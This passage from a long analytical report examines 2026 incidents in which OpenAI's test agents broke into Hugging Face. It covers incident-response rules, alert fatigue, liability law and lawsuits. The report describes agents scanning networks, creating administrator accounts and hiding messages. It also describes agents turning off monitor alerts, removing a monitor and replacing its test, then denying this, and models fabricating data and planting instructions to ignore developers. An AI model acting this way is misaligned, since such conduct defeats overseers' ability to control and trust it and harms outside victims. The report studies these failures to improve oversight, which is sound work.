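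Putting an event in the wrong category can keep it from being escalated. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, the company treated the episode as a research finding, but it handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Staff who respond to a security incident normally ask early on whom they need to contact, a habit that researchers who find something interesting don't have. The Next Web also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

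A page is an urgent message that reaches on-call staff at any hour. Paging fails if the threshold is so high that serious alerts wait in a queue, or if the person paged has no authority to stop the agent.

### OpenAI's response rules

OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can disprove the alert within 30 minutes.

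OpenAI had only planned or begun building much of the rest when it published these rules. By October some of it was in use:

| Rule or tool | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification within 30 minutes, 24-hour paging | In place, with 30 minutes as a goal | In use, but only the top level, P0, pages the security team at once |
| Severity triggers for misalignment | In development | A severity scale is in use, but its full criteria are unclear |
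| Decision rights | Planned | Unclear |
| Tools to find and halt tests across the company | In development | OpenAI reports better shutdown systems |
| Automatic stop if nobody answers a page | In development | Unclear |
| Automatic stop for work without adequate monitoring | Not announced | In development |

The most important open question is who decides whether to pause the agents. OpenAI's rule lists the safety, security and research teams together, and they may disagree, because the research team wants its experiment to finish. Unless OpenAI has written down whose view prevails, the agents could keep running while the teams discuss an expected pause at length. The August plan includes a commitment to clarify this and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

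After its own breaches, Anthropic instead built a monitor for its internal cybersecurity tests that ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping automatically suits a test, which can usually be rerun if it was stopped by mistake, but mistakenly stopping a large training run may be expensive enough to justify asking a person first.

### The alert of 27 June under the new rules

If the June alert had arrived under these rules, the outcome would have depended mostly on its severity level. OpenAI's draft triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, and the June responders found both. But OpenAI has not said what severity level it assigns to each trigger. It also described the pause rule in connection with monitors that read an agent's reasoning. The June alert came from a network security tool, so the rule might not have applied.

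Suppose the alert reached the top level. The responders would have had half an hour to show that it was false, and they could not have done so, because their own investigation confirmed that the agents were scanning the network. OpenAI would therefore have expected a pause. Arguing that hacking is normal in a hacking test would not have helped, because the exception covers false alarms, not true alarms that seem harmless. This rule is an improvement, but it would help if OpenAI defined "false positive", since a tired responder could stretch the term to cover any behaviour the test was likely to produce.

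At a lower level, security and research staff would have received a notice, and one of them might have understood the message board, but nothing would have required them to stop.

Even a prompt pause on 27 June would have prevented the breach only if staff had used it to find out what the agents had been trying to do. The responders seem to have missed the agents' new administrator accounts, and the interruption in early July did not hold the agents back for long.

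### Containing the agents and keeping the evidence

In ordinary incident response, a security team can often contain an intruder by disconnecting the infected machine. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May doubted that this would work for agents, which can use several tools and connected services at once. They wanted more attention to withdrawing an agent's passwords and permissions. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Disconnecting one server would have left most of these accounts and repositories in place.

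Workshop participants also warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The agencies therefore recommend that software shut down the affected runs and that operators pause similar agents, even if those have not yet misbehaved. If one agent has found a hole, others running on the same model may find it too.

Containment can destroy evidence, because responders want to wipe a compromised system while investigators want it exactly as the agent left it. On 5 July, OpenAI sensibly preserved the package store's storage before rebuilding the store. The agencies recommend keeping the model, intermediate versions from training, the test environment, and logs that an agent cannot alter. They also recommend keeping records of actions that a safeguard rejected, which show what the agent was trying to do.

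Good records matter more with agents than with ordinary software because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, so an investigator who reruns the task may see nothing wrong. But the National Law Review notes that keeping everything may conflict with a company's schedule for deleting old data and with its privacy obligations, and advises companies to resolve this before an incident.

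### Finding the cause

A root-cause analysis should explain why the agent acted as it did and why nobody stopped it. OpenAI's repair of the package store in early July dealt only with how the agents had become administrators. Why they sought that access is harder to explain, and a deadline makes it tempting to leave the question out.

The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from outside the family that misbehaved. METR and Redwood Research's investigation would have partly fallen short of this, because it relied heavily on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. With transcripts this long, investigators have to use a model, but it should be one with less connection to the case.

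The other problem is candour. Hoefer observes that a frank report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies can protect part of an investigation by having lawyers direct it, since communications with lawyers are often confidential in court. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review recommends this where appropriate. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, but it still published a long report, which disclosed the technical facts and largely left out the staff's decisions.

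### Telling victims and the public

The agencies want operators to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to the real target. They also want operators to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Laboratories have often been much slower than this guidance implies. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's May break-ins.

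On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents it had not reported before and announced a procedure for informing the public about such cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that affect third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

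OpenAI chose to report six incidents. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Another model searched GitHub for exposed passwords to online services and, when it still couldn't get the company earnings it needed, made up the figures. In the other three incidents, agents uploaded files to public sites or exchanged answers through the package store. The earliest incident happened the previous October, almost a year before readers learned of it.

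Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, called the disclosures voluntary and said no industry-wide standard existed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing failures without being forced to, but it also decides what qualifies, which track a case belongs on and when an investigation is over. An employee whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership, who may have a release to protect. The cases most likely to have hurt outsiders go on the slowest track. There are fair reasons for this, since publishing too early could expose a flaw the victim has not yet fixed, but the delay makes it more important to notify the victim directly. The target times Fried and Sabin report are for publication, not for notifying victims.

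### Approving a restart

The agencies recommend restarting only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also recommend recording the decision and the remaining risk. OpenAI has published no such record for its restart on 7 July.

Before a restart, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown tools all work. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would catch it. A replay is a good minimum, but it tests only the route that the agents took last time. OpenAI had closed the route its agents used to become administrators in June, so its controls might well have passed a replay on 7 July, a few hours before the agents got online another way. A better test is to have agents try to break out, as OpenAI did before its October restart.

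The agencies add a precaution, "training-safe recovery", for incidents that happen in training. The repair must not reward the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Two OpenAI bodies could take part in a restart decision: the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of internal safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. Both reviewed the repairs after the breach, but it is unclear whether either would hear about an ordinary restart like the one in July.

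### Agents that weakened the monitors

On 3 and 6 October, two agents at OpenAI interfered with the first step of the chain. Both were doing routine engineering work on monitored systems and were not attacking anything, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from a Slack channel into test tasks, and told it not to post any messages there. Mynavi News reports that the misalignment monitor then called for a review but could not save its reasons to a database, which halted the work. The researcher told the agent to change where the data went and run the job again. The agent passed this job to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. Both at first concluded that the ban on messages did not apply to automatic safety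 alerts. The main agent later reversed that conclusion and ordered the alerts turned off, and the subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was notified, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of an existing program. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. When Astra delegated the job, it weakened the warning to an instruction to keep the monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents then took that phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked Astra directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

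OpenAI detected both cases the same day. Neither was rated P0, so neither triggered an immediate page to the security team or an automatic stop. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. The lower rating is reasonable when measured by the damage done.

But damage is a poor measure of this kind of act, because removing a monitor hides whatever happens next. Help Net Security also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent that was still monitored launched new work with monitoring turned off. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal practices, published ten days after the second incident, call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. Under such a policy, removing a monitor should stop the affected work even if nothing else has gone wrong.

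OpenAI instead chose to prevent the act by giving its Auto-Review model specific instructions to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. If this works, it is better than paging someone, because the monitor stays on and nobody has to be woken. However, OpenAI had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI also plans to require a monitoring safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement.

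The cause is still uncertain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. They may not have understood why the monitoring mattered, or they may tend to avoid being watched and look for an excuse. OpenAI intends to investigate by comparing matched tests, rerunning agents from the same point and examining the models' internal activity. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions could correct a misunderstanding but would do little to change a tendency to avoid monitoring.

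OpenAI published the reports fairly quickly, on 20 October, 12 weekdays after the first incident and 10 after the second. That would just meet its target for cases needing a minor investigation.

### A hundred false alarms a day

OpenAI could have rated the October incidents P0, the top level, and paged somebody. But every incident rated that high takes up responders' time, which limits how cautious a laboratory can be.

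Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory runs 10,000 agents a day and 10 of them misbehave seriously. Its monitor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The laboratory would then get about 109 warnings a day, of which about 100 would be false.

| | Runs per day | Share flagged | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Behaving properly | 9,990 | 1% | About 100 |

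About 11 of every 12 alerts from this seemingly accurate monitor are false, because well-behaved runs are much more common than misbehaving ones. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 54 hours a day, which would occupy seven people for a full shift. Each person would check about 15 alerts a day and, on roughly one day in four, would find no real ones.

If the monitor caught all 10 bad runs, the staff would have only one more alert to check. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave them about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, which would take less than ten hours to check.

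OpenAI's published figures suggest a much lighter review load in at least one part of the company. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 produced moderate alerts that needed human review, or roughly seven a day, which a small team could read carefully. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and no session produced an alert at the highest level.

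But those figures date from March and cover coding work, where agents probably had less reason to attack their surroundings than in a nearly impossible hacking test. Few alerts can also mean that a monitor misses a lot. Since the breach, OpenAI has extended monitoring to training and evaluations, where agents cheat routinely, so the number of alerts has very likely risen.

The 30-minute pause rule makes accuracy even more important. If it applied to all 109 alerts in the example, staff would have to conclusively disprove about 100 false ones every day or interrupt legitimate work, and researchers would soon object. The rule is practical only if few alerts reach the top level. People who have seen many harmless warnings must then use their own judgement on most of the rest.

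### How people get used to warnings

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way that judgement goes wrong, which she called the "normalization of deviance". The book studies the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers studied the damage and found a reason to think it was tolerable, and the next shuttle came back safely. They gradually came to expect damage that had first looked to them like a fault.

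Vaughan's main point was that this did not require anybody to be reckless or break the rules. People followed their procedures, and the standard of what was acceptable moved a little with each decision, so nobody had to accept the whole change at once.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where staff were used to harmless cheating. An agent that wrote to a shared store in May was slightly stranger than one that looked up an answer, and agents that scanned the network in June were slightly stranger again. To a responder who had watched dozens of odd episodes end harmlessly, letting the test continue would have seemed normal. When no outsider complained during the following week, the advice to continue would have appeared sound. This is a guess, as the responders have not spoken publicly. They may instead have been new, busy or badly informed.

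The comparison with *Challenger* also has a limit. The engineers there examined a small number of flights in detail, whereas laboratory staff may have only minutes for each alert and can dismiss a real warning because they did not have time to understand it. False alarms make this worse, because staff who come to believe that alerts are usually harmless spend less time on the next one.

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of alerts people see. In the hypothetical laboratory, a second automatic check that passed 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones would cut the daily total from 109 to about 18. It would also miss roughly one more real case a day, so somebody should regularly read a sample of the rejected alerts. Fixing impossible tasks before a run also helps because it removes a common reason for agents to misbehave.

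Before a test begins, a laboratory can write down which events will stop it, so that the standard does not drift. For ExploitGym, the rule might have been that any scan of OpenAI's own network ends the run. Staff could still change the rule, but only openly and ideally with the agreement of someone who does not need the results. A laboratory can also run drills, secretly planting realistic cases of misbehaviour among the day's alerts to measure how often responders dismiss them.

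Finally, a decision to continue should be recorded as clearly as a decision to stop, with a name, a reason and a deadline for review. Reviewers can then count the episodes that staff dismissed. Hoefer makes the related point that a collection of near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. With such a record, whoever approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July could have read that responders had found the agents using a message board ten days earlier, and asked whether anyone had dealt with it.

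## When continuing after a warning is negligent or reckless

A laboratory that records why its staff let an agent continue also creates evidence for anyone who later sues. In an American court, the outcome would depend largely on what the staff knew at the time and what a reasonable person would have done about it.

### Negligence, recklessness and the effect of a warning

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take to prevent a foreseeable harm. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

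If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, duty would probably be the easiest element to prove, since OpenAI created the risk by running the agents. To show breach, Hugging Face would point to the advice of 27 June that the test could continue. Causation would be harder to prove, because OpenAI could reply that a short pause would have changed nothing unless staff had used it to investigate the agents' behaviour.

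Damage is a weak point in a negligence case against OpenAI. A lawyer told MLex (2026) that there was no "obviously significant" damage beyond the time Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's policy manager, said that the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records. That seems too generous to OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own reconstruction found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Even so, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases.

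Recklessness is more serious than negligence. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines recklessness in section 2.02 as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Under the same section, a person who should have been aware of such a risk but was not is only negligent.

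Tort law, which governs claims for compensation, defines recklessness somewhat more widely. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person can be reckless without admitting the risk even to themselves, if they knew facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The precaution must also have been so easy relative to the danger that failing to take it shows indifference.

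A warning makes harm more foreseeable, so reasonable care requires more than it did before. Someone who learns of the risk from the warning and carries on may be reckless, where previously they would have been negligent at most. But someone who reads an alert and honestly concludes that there is no danger has not consciously disregarded a risk.

The responders of 27 June knew that agents were moving through OpenAI's network in ways the test did not call for. The danger to that network was obvious, but the danger to outsiders was less so, because nothing published shows that these responders knew about the forbidden internet access another team had seen in May. On the public evidence, a claim of negligence is therefore considerably stronger than one of recklessness.

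### How one alert changes the calculation

In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

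Suppose stopping a test would cost a laboratory $200,000 and a breach would cause $20 million in losses. The break-even probability of a breach is then $200,000 divided by $20 million, or 1%. If a breach is more likely than that, and stopping would prevent it, the laboratory should stop.

Suppose the laboratory starts with a 0.2% chance of a breach. How far an alert should raise this depends on how much more often such alerts occur in tests that are heading for a breach than in tests that are not:

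| Hypothetical situation | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Is stopping worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.2% | $40,000 | No |
| One alert, 3 times as common before a breach | 0.6% | About $120,000 | No |
| Two such alerts, independent of each other | 1.8% | About $350,000 | Yes |
| One alert, 10 times as common before a breach | 2.0% | About $390,000 | Yes |

A single alert is enough to make continuing negligent or reckless if it is a little more than five times as common before a breach as when no breach follows. Two weaker alerts can be enough together, but only if the same person hears about both.

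The laboratory also has cheaper options than stopping. If cutting the agents off from the network would remove the danger for $20,000, it is worth doing at a 0.1% probability of harm, so the laboratory should have done it before any alert arrived. After the strong alert, the same $20,000 would prevent an expected loss nearly twenty times as large. Refusing to spend it would begin to look like the indifference that the tort definition of recklessness describes.

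Nobody at OpenAI could have put reliable numbers into this formula on 27 June, and juries rarely do so either, but it is still useful for catching a common mistake. A laboratory pays the whole cost of stopping, while outsiders bear much of the loss from a breach. Managers may therefore compare B with only the laboratory's share of L, although the law also counts the outsiders' losses.

### What a company knows when its staff know different things

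By the end of June, one OpenAI team had seen unauthorized internet access, the responders had found agents moving through the network, and the people running the tests knew that the classifiers were off. Executives had also received the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, if those emails came before July. Perhaps no one person knew all of this.

A court could find OpenAI negligent even if no executive heard about the alert. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work if the information matters to their jobs, so the responders' knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

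The collective-knowledge doctrine goes further by adding together what a company's employees know. Its main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 federal appeals court decision. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved this instruction because a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing its work so finely that no employee knew enough to be guilty.

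Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can create a guilty state of mind that no person ever had. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the bank's conviction rested on evidence that staff had deliberately ignored their duty. In 2010 another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, refused to let the government use this method to prove a company's knowledge under the False Claims Act.

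The doctrine suits negligence, since a company that scatters its warnings among teams can fairly be blamed for failing to put them together. It is much harder to apply to recklessness, which requires conscious disregard, because combining what two half-informed employees knew does not show that either of them saw the danger and ignored it. Prosecutors would have a better case if they could show that somebody suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out. The executives' reported answer to the emails, that tests had to go ahead quickly, shows impatience but not necessarily deliberate avoidance.

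The same difficulty helps explain why an individual driver was easier to prosecute than Uber. The Model Penal Code would generally make a company guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. But federal courts can convict a company for a crime that an ordinary employee commits on its behalf.

### Directors' duties

Directors have a separate duty to oversee the company, which Delaware's courts have developed since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. It matters here because OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Directors breach the duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for bringing important risks to their attention, or if they knowingly ignore the risks reported through it. Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the victims.

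Plaintiffs seldom win, because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed after contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no regular process for discussing food safety, the most important risk in its business. Containing dangerous agents is arguably as central to a frontier laboratory as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

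OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, so a claim that it had no oversight system would probably fail. A shareholder would need evidence that warnings reached the directors and that they chose to do nothing. No public account shows this. The executives are more exposed, because a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. If executives received the emails and kept them from the board, that would be a better basis for a claim than anything known about the directors.

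### Hacking laws when nobody intended the access

If an OpenAI employee had typed the commands that the agents ran, prosecutors would very likely have charged that employee with hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* why the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, nevertheless fits these cases badly.

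The Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. On 11 July nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the current Act.

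The Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they gained access intentionally. Victims can also sue under it, but not for negligent software design. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the "intent problem".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance. After several incidents, Kajunju added, any lawyer could say the laboratories know what their agents can do.

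That argument supports recklessness better than intent, since knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is different from intending it to. The argument is stronger if a laboratory repeats a test that has already gone wrong. Agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of AISI's runs, so anyone who repeated the same test dozens of times without changing it could be almost certain of another incident.

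Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, rejects talk of agents that "break loose". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his view that audit trails show the systems carrying out instructions, which would make whoever gave the instructions responsible. He is right that a company cannot shift blame onto its software. But METR found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite clear orders to use one specified weakness. A better reason to hold OpenAI responsible is that it chose to run such agents with little supervision.

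### Product liability and unreleased models

Product liability does not require intent and often does not require negligence, so a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, in The National Law Review, points out that US courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, and what counts as a defect in software designed to act by itself.

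The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays.

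A research prototype that OpenAI ran only on its own network would probably fall outside the directive. It is less clear whether the directive covers an unreleased model that a laboratory's staff in Dublin or Paris use for everyday work, since that could count as commercial use. No court has yet had to decide this question.

Hugging Face could not use the directive in any case, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive does not cover property or data that people use exclusively for work. It could help a person whose personal files a released agent deletes, but it offers very little to the companies that agents broke into in 2026.

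### American investigations and lawsuits

The authorities have mostly turned to consumer-protection law, which does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in:

| Who | Latest step reported | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI, 3 August | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and privacy law |
| Alabama | Subpoena to OpenAI, announced 24 August | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer law |
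| FTC | Civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 October | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| US Senate | Subcommittee hearing on rogue agents, around the end of September | Congressional oversight |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Lawsuit against OpenAI, 29 September | California's hacking and unfair-competition laws |
| Florida | Request for an injunction against OpenAI | Claims about unsafe products and false advertising |
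| California | Lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition |

None of these steps is a finding of fault.

The attorneys general wrote in their August letter that OpenAI was "on notice" of the risks (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees were struggling to keep up with the data. The May observation and the June alert, which OpenAI's technical report later described, are better evidence.

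In the letter, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including any complaints about safeguards in testing, and warned that courts can penalize a company for failing to do so. That request would cover the two employees' emails, although the press did not report them until eight weeks later. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that had led to the breach until it could run such tests responsibly.

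Alabama's subpoena followed three weeks later. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". This overstates the evidence, since OpenAI had some monitoring and responders who read an alert. OpenAI answered that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

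CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. According to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make executives testify. Their testimony could establish who at OpenAI decided what in June, if the questions go beyond marketing.

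Ferguson's earlier views may make it harder for him to bring an unfairness case. In 2024, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls, he argued that the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it has proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The Hugging Face breach harmed few consumers, if any. A deception case might be easier, because the FTC would compare what a laboratory told the public about its safeguards with what it did.

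Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senators can obtain evidence and embarrass a company, but they cannot find it liable.

LASST filed the first lawsuit over the breach, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew before the breach that its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's hacking law requires knowing access, so LASST faces much the same obstacle as a federal prosecutor. It also has to show a loss of its own. For this it relies on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident, and Hugging Face is not part of the case (Business Today,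 *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT for minors. The state's later request for an injunction cites the agents' break-ins but also covers advertising and children's data, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

California's case is the most direct test of whether OpenAI should have expected the breach. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. California wants a court to order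 better safeguards and fine each of two OpenAI entities $2,500 per violation. Penalties for 80 violations would total only $400,000, so the order would matter much more than the money unless the court counted far more violations.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's slow response to the escape of 20 September. OpenAI could not claim that the danger was unfamiliar, because the Hugging Face incident had happened only two months earlier. However, the only known result of the September escape was a conversation with a chatbot.

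### Hindsight and other defences

In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) quotes OpenAI qualifying its admission about the early signals with the words "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a real problem in negligence cases. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance said the city should pay, while more than half of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

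A fair judge should therefore ignore the July breach and ask what the facts known in June justified. Agents were scanning their operator's own network, which was reason enough to pause. The defence that a warning is clear only in hindsight is much stronger for the stray files of early May.

OpenAI's later adoption of a stricter pause rule doesn't prove that its earlier practice was negligent. American courts generally don't allow such improvements as evidence of fault, because that would discourage companies from making them. A plaintiff may still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

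The volume of alerts can excuse an individual who had two minutes for each one, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which decides how many agents to run and how many people to hire. It also doesn't apply to the 27 June alert, which responders had time to trace to its source.

Novelty is a limited defence, because negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. OpenAI could therefore be negligent without knowing about the particular flaws in the package store. Showing that other laboratories were equally lax would not help it much either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

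The main model was a prototype never meant for release, which matters for product liability but hardly at all for negligence. If anything, it counts against OpenAI. A customer who misused a public product might share the blame, but OpenAI had sole control of the prototype and had chosen to run it without its usual safeguards.

The value of safety testing deserves more weight. In Hand's formula, the knowledge that a laboratory gives up by stopping is part of the burden. But on 27 June OpenAI could have paused testing for a few days, found out what the agents were doing and resumed with better isolation. Anthropic's contractor could likewise have checked the network connections without giving up any results.

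Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, wants OpenAI's management replaced. A board can dismiss an executive because it has lost confidence in them, without proof of negligence, so the legal defences above don't rebut his demand. The reported reply to the two employees is the best evidence for his view, because it suggests that release dates took priority over monitoring. But new managers would face the same competitors and deadlines. The board should at least find out who answered those emails and who approved the restart of 7 July before deciding who to dismiss.

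### Moral responsibility among many people

A court that found OpenAI liable would normally order the company to pay without deciding which of its people behaved badly. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of identifying who is responsible "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a bad outcome, each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented it.

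However, blaming one person does not have to mean blaming another less. If an executive refused to pay for monitoring and a responder misjudged an alert, the responder's mistake does not make the executive's any less serious. Luck also matters less to morality than to the law. If Hugging Face's defences had held, the company would have had little to sue over, but the decision of 27 June would have been no wiser.

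People deserve more blame the more they understood and the more they could change. The late-May team may deserve none if it reported what it saw to someone who could act. The responders made a poor decision with incomplete information and no easy way to stop the tests. If the Times's account is right, any executive who responded to a warning about monitoring by citing a release date had more power and more time to act than either group.

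## Reporting duties already in law

A laboratory may have to report an incident to a regulator even if nobody there was negligent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require such reports, though New York's and Illinois' do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Each law defines which incidents must be reported, and legislators settled all of these definitions before the public knew that agents were breaking into other companies.

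### Who must report, to whom and by when

New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The European reporting duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act.

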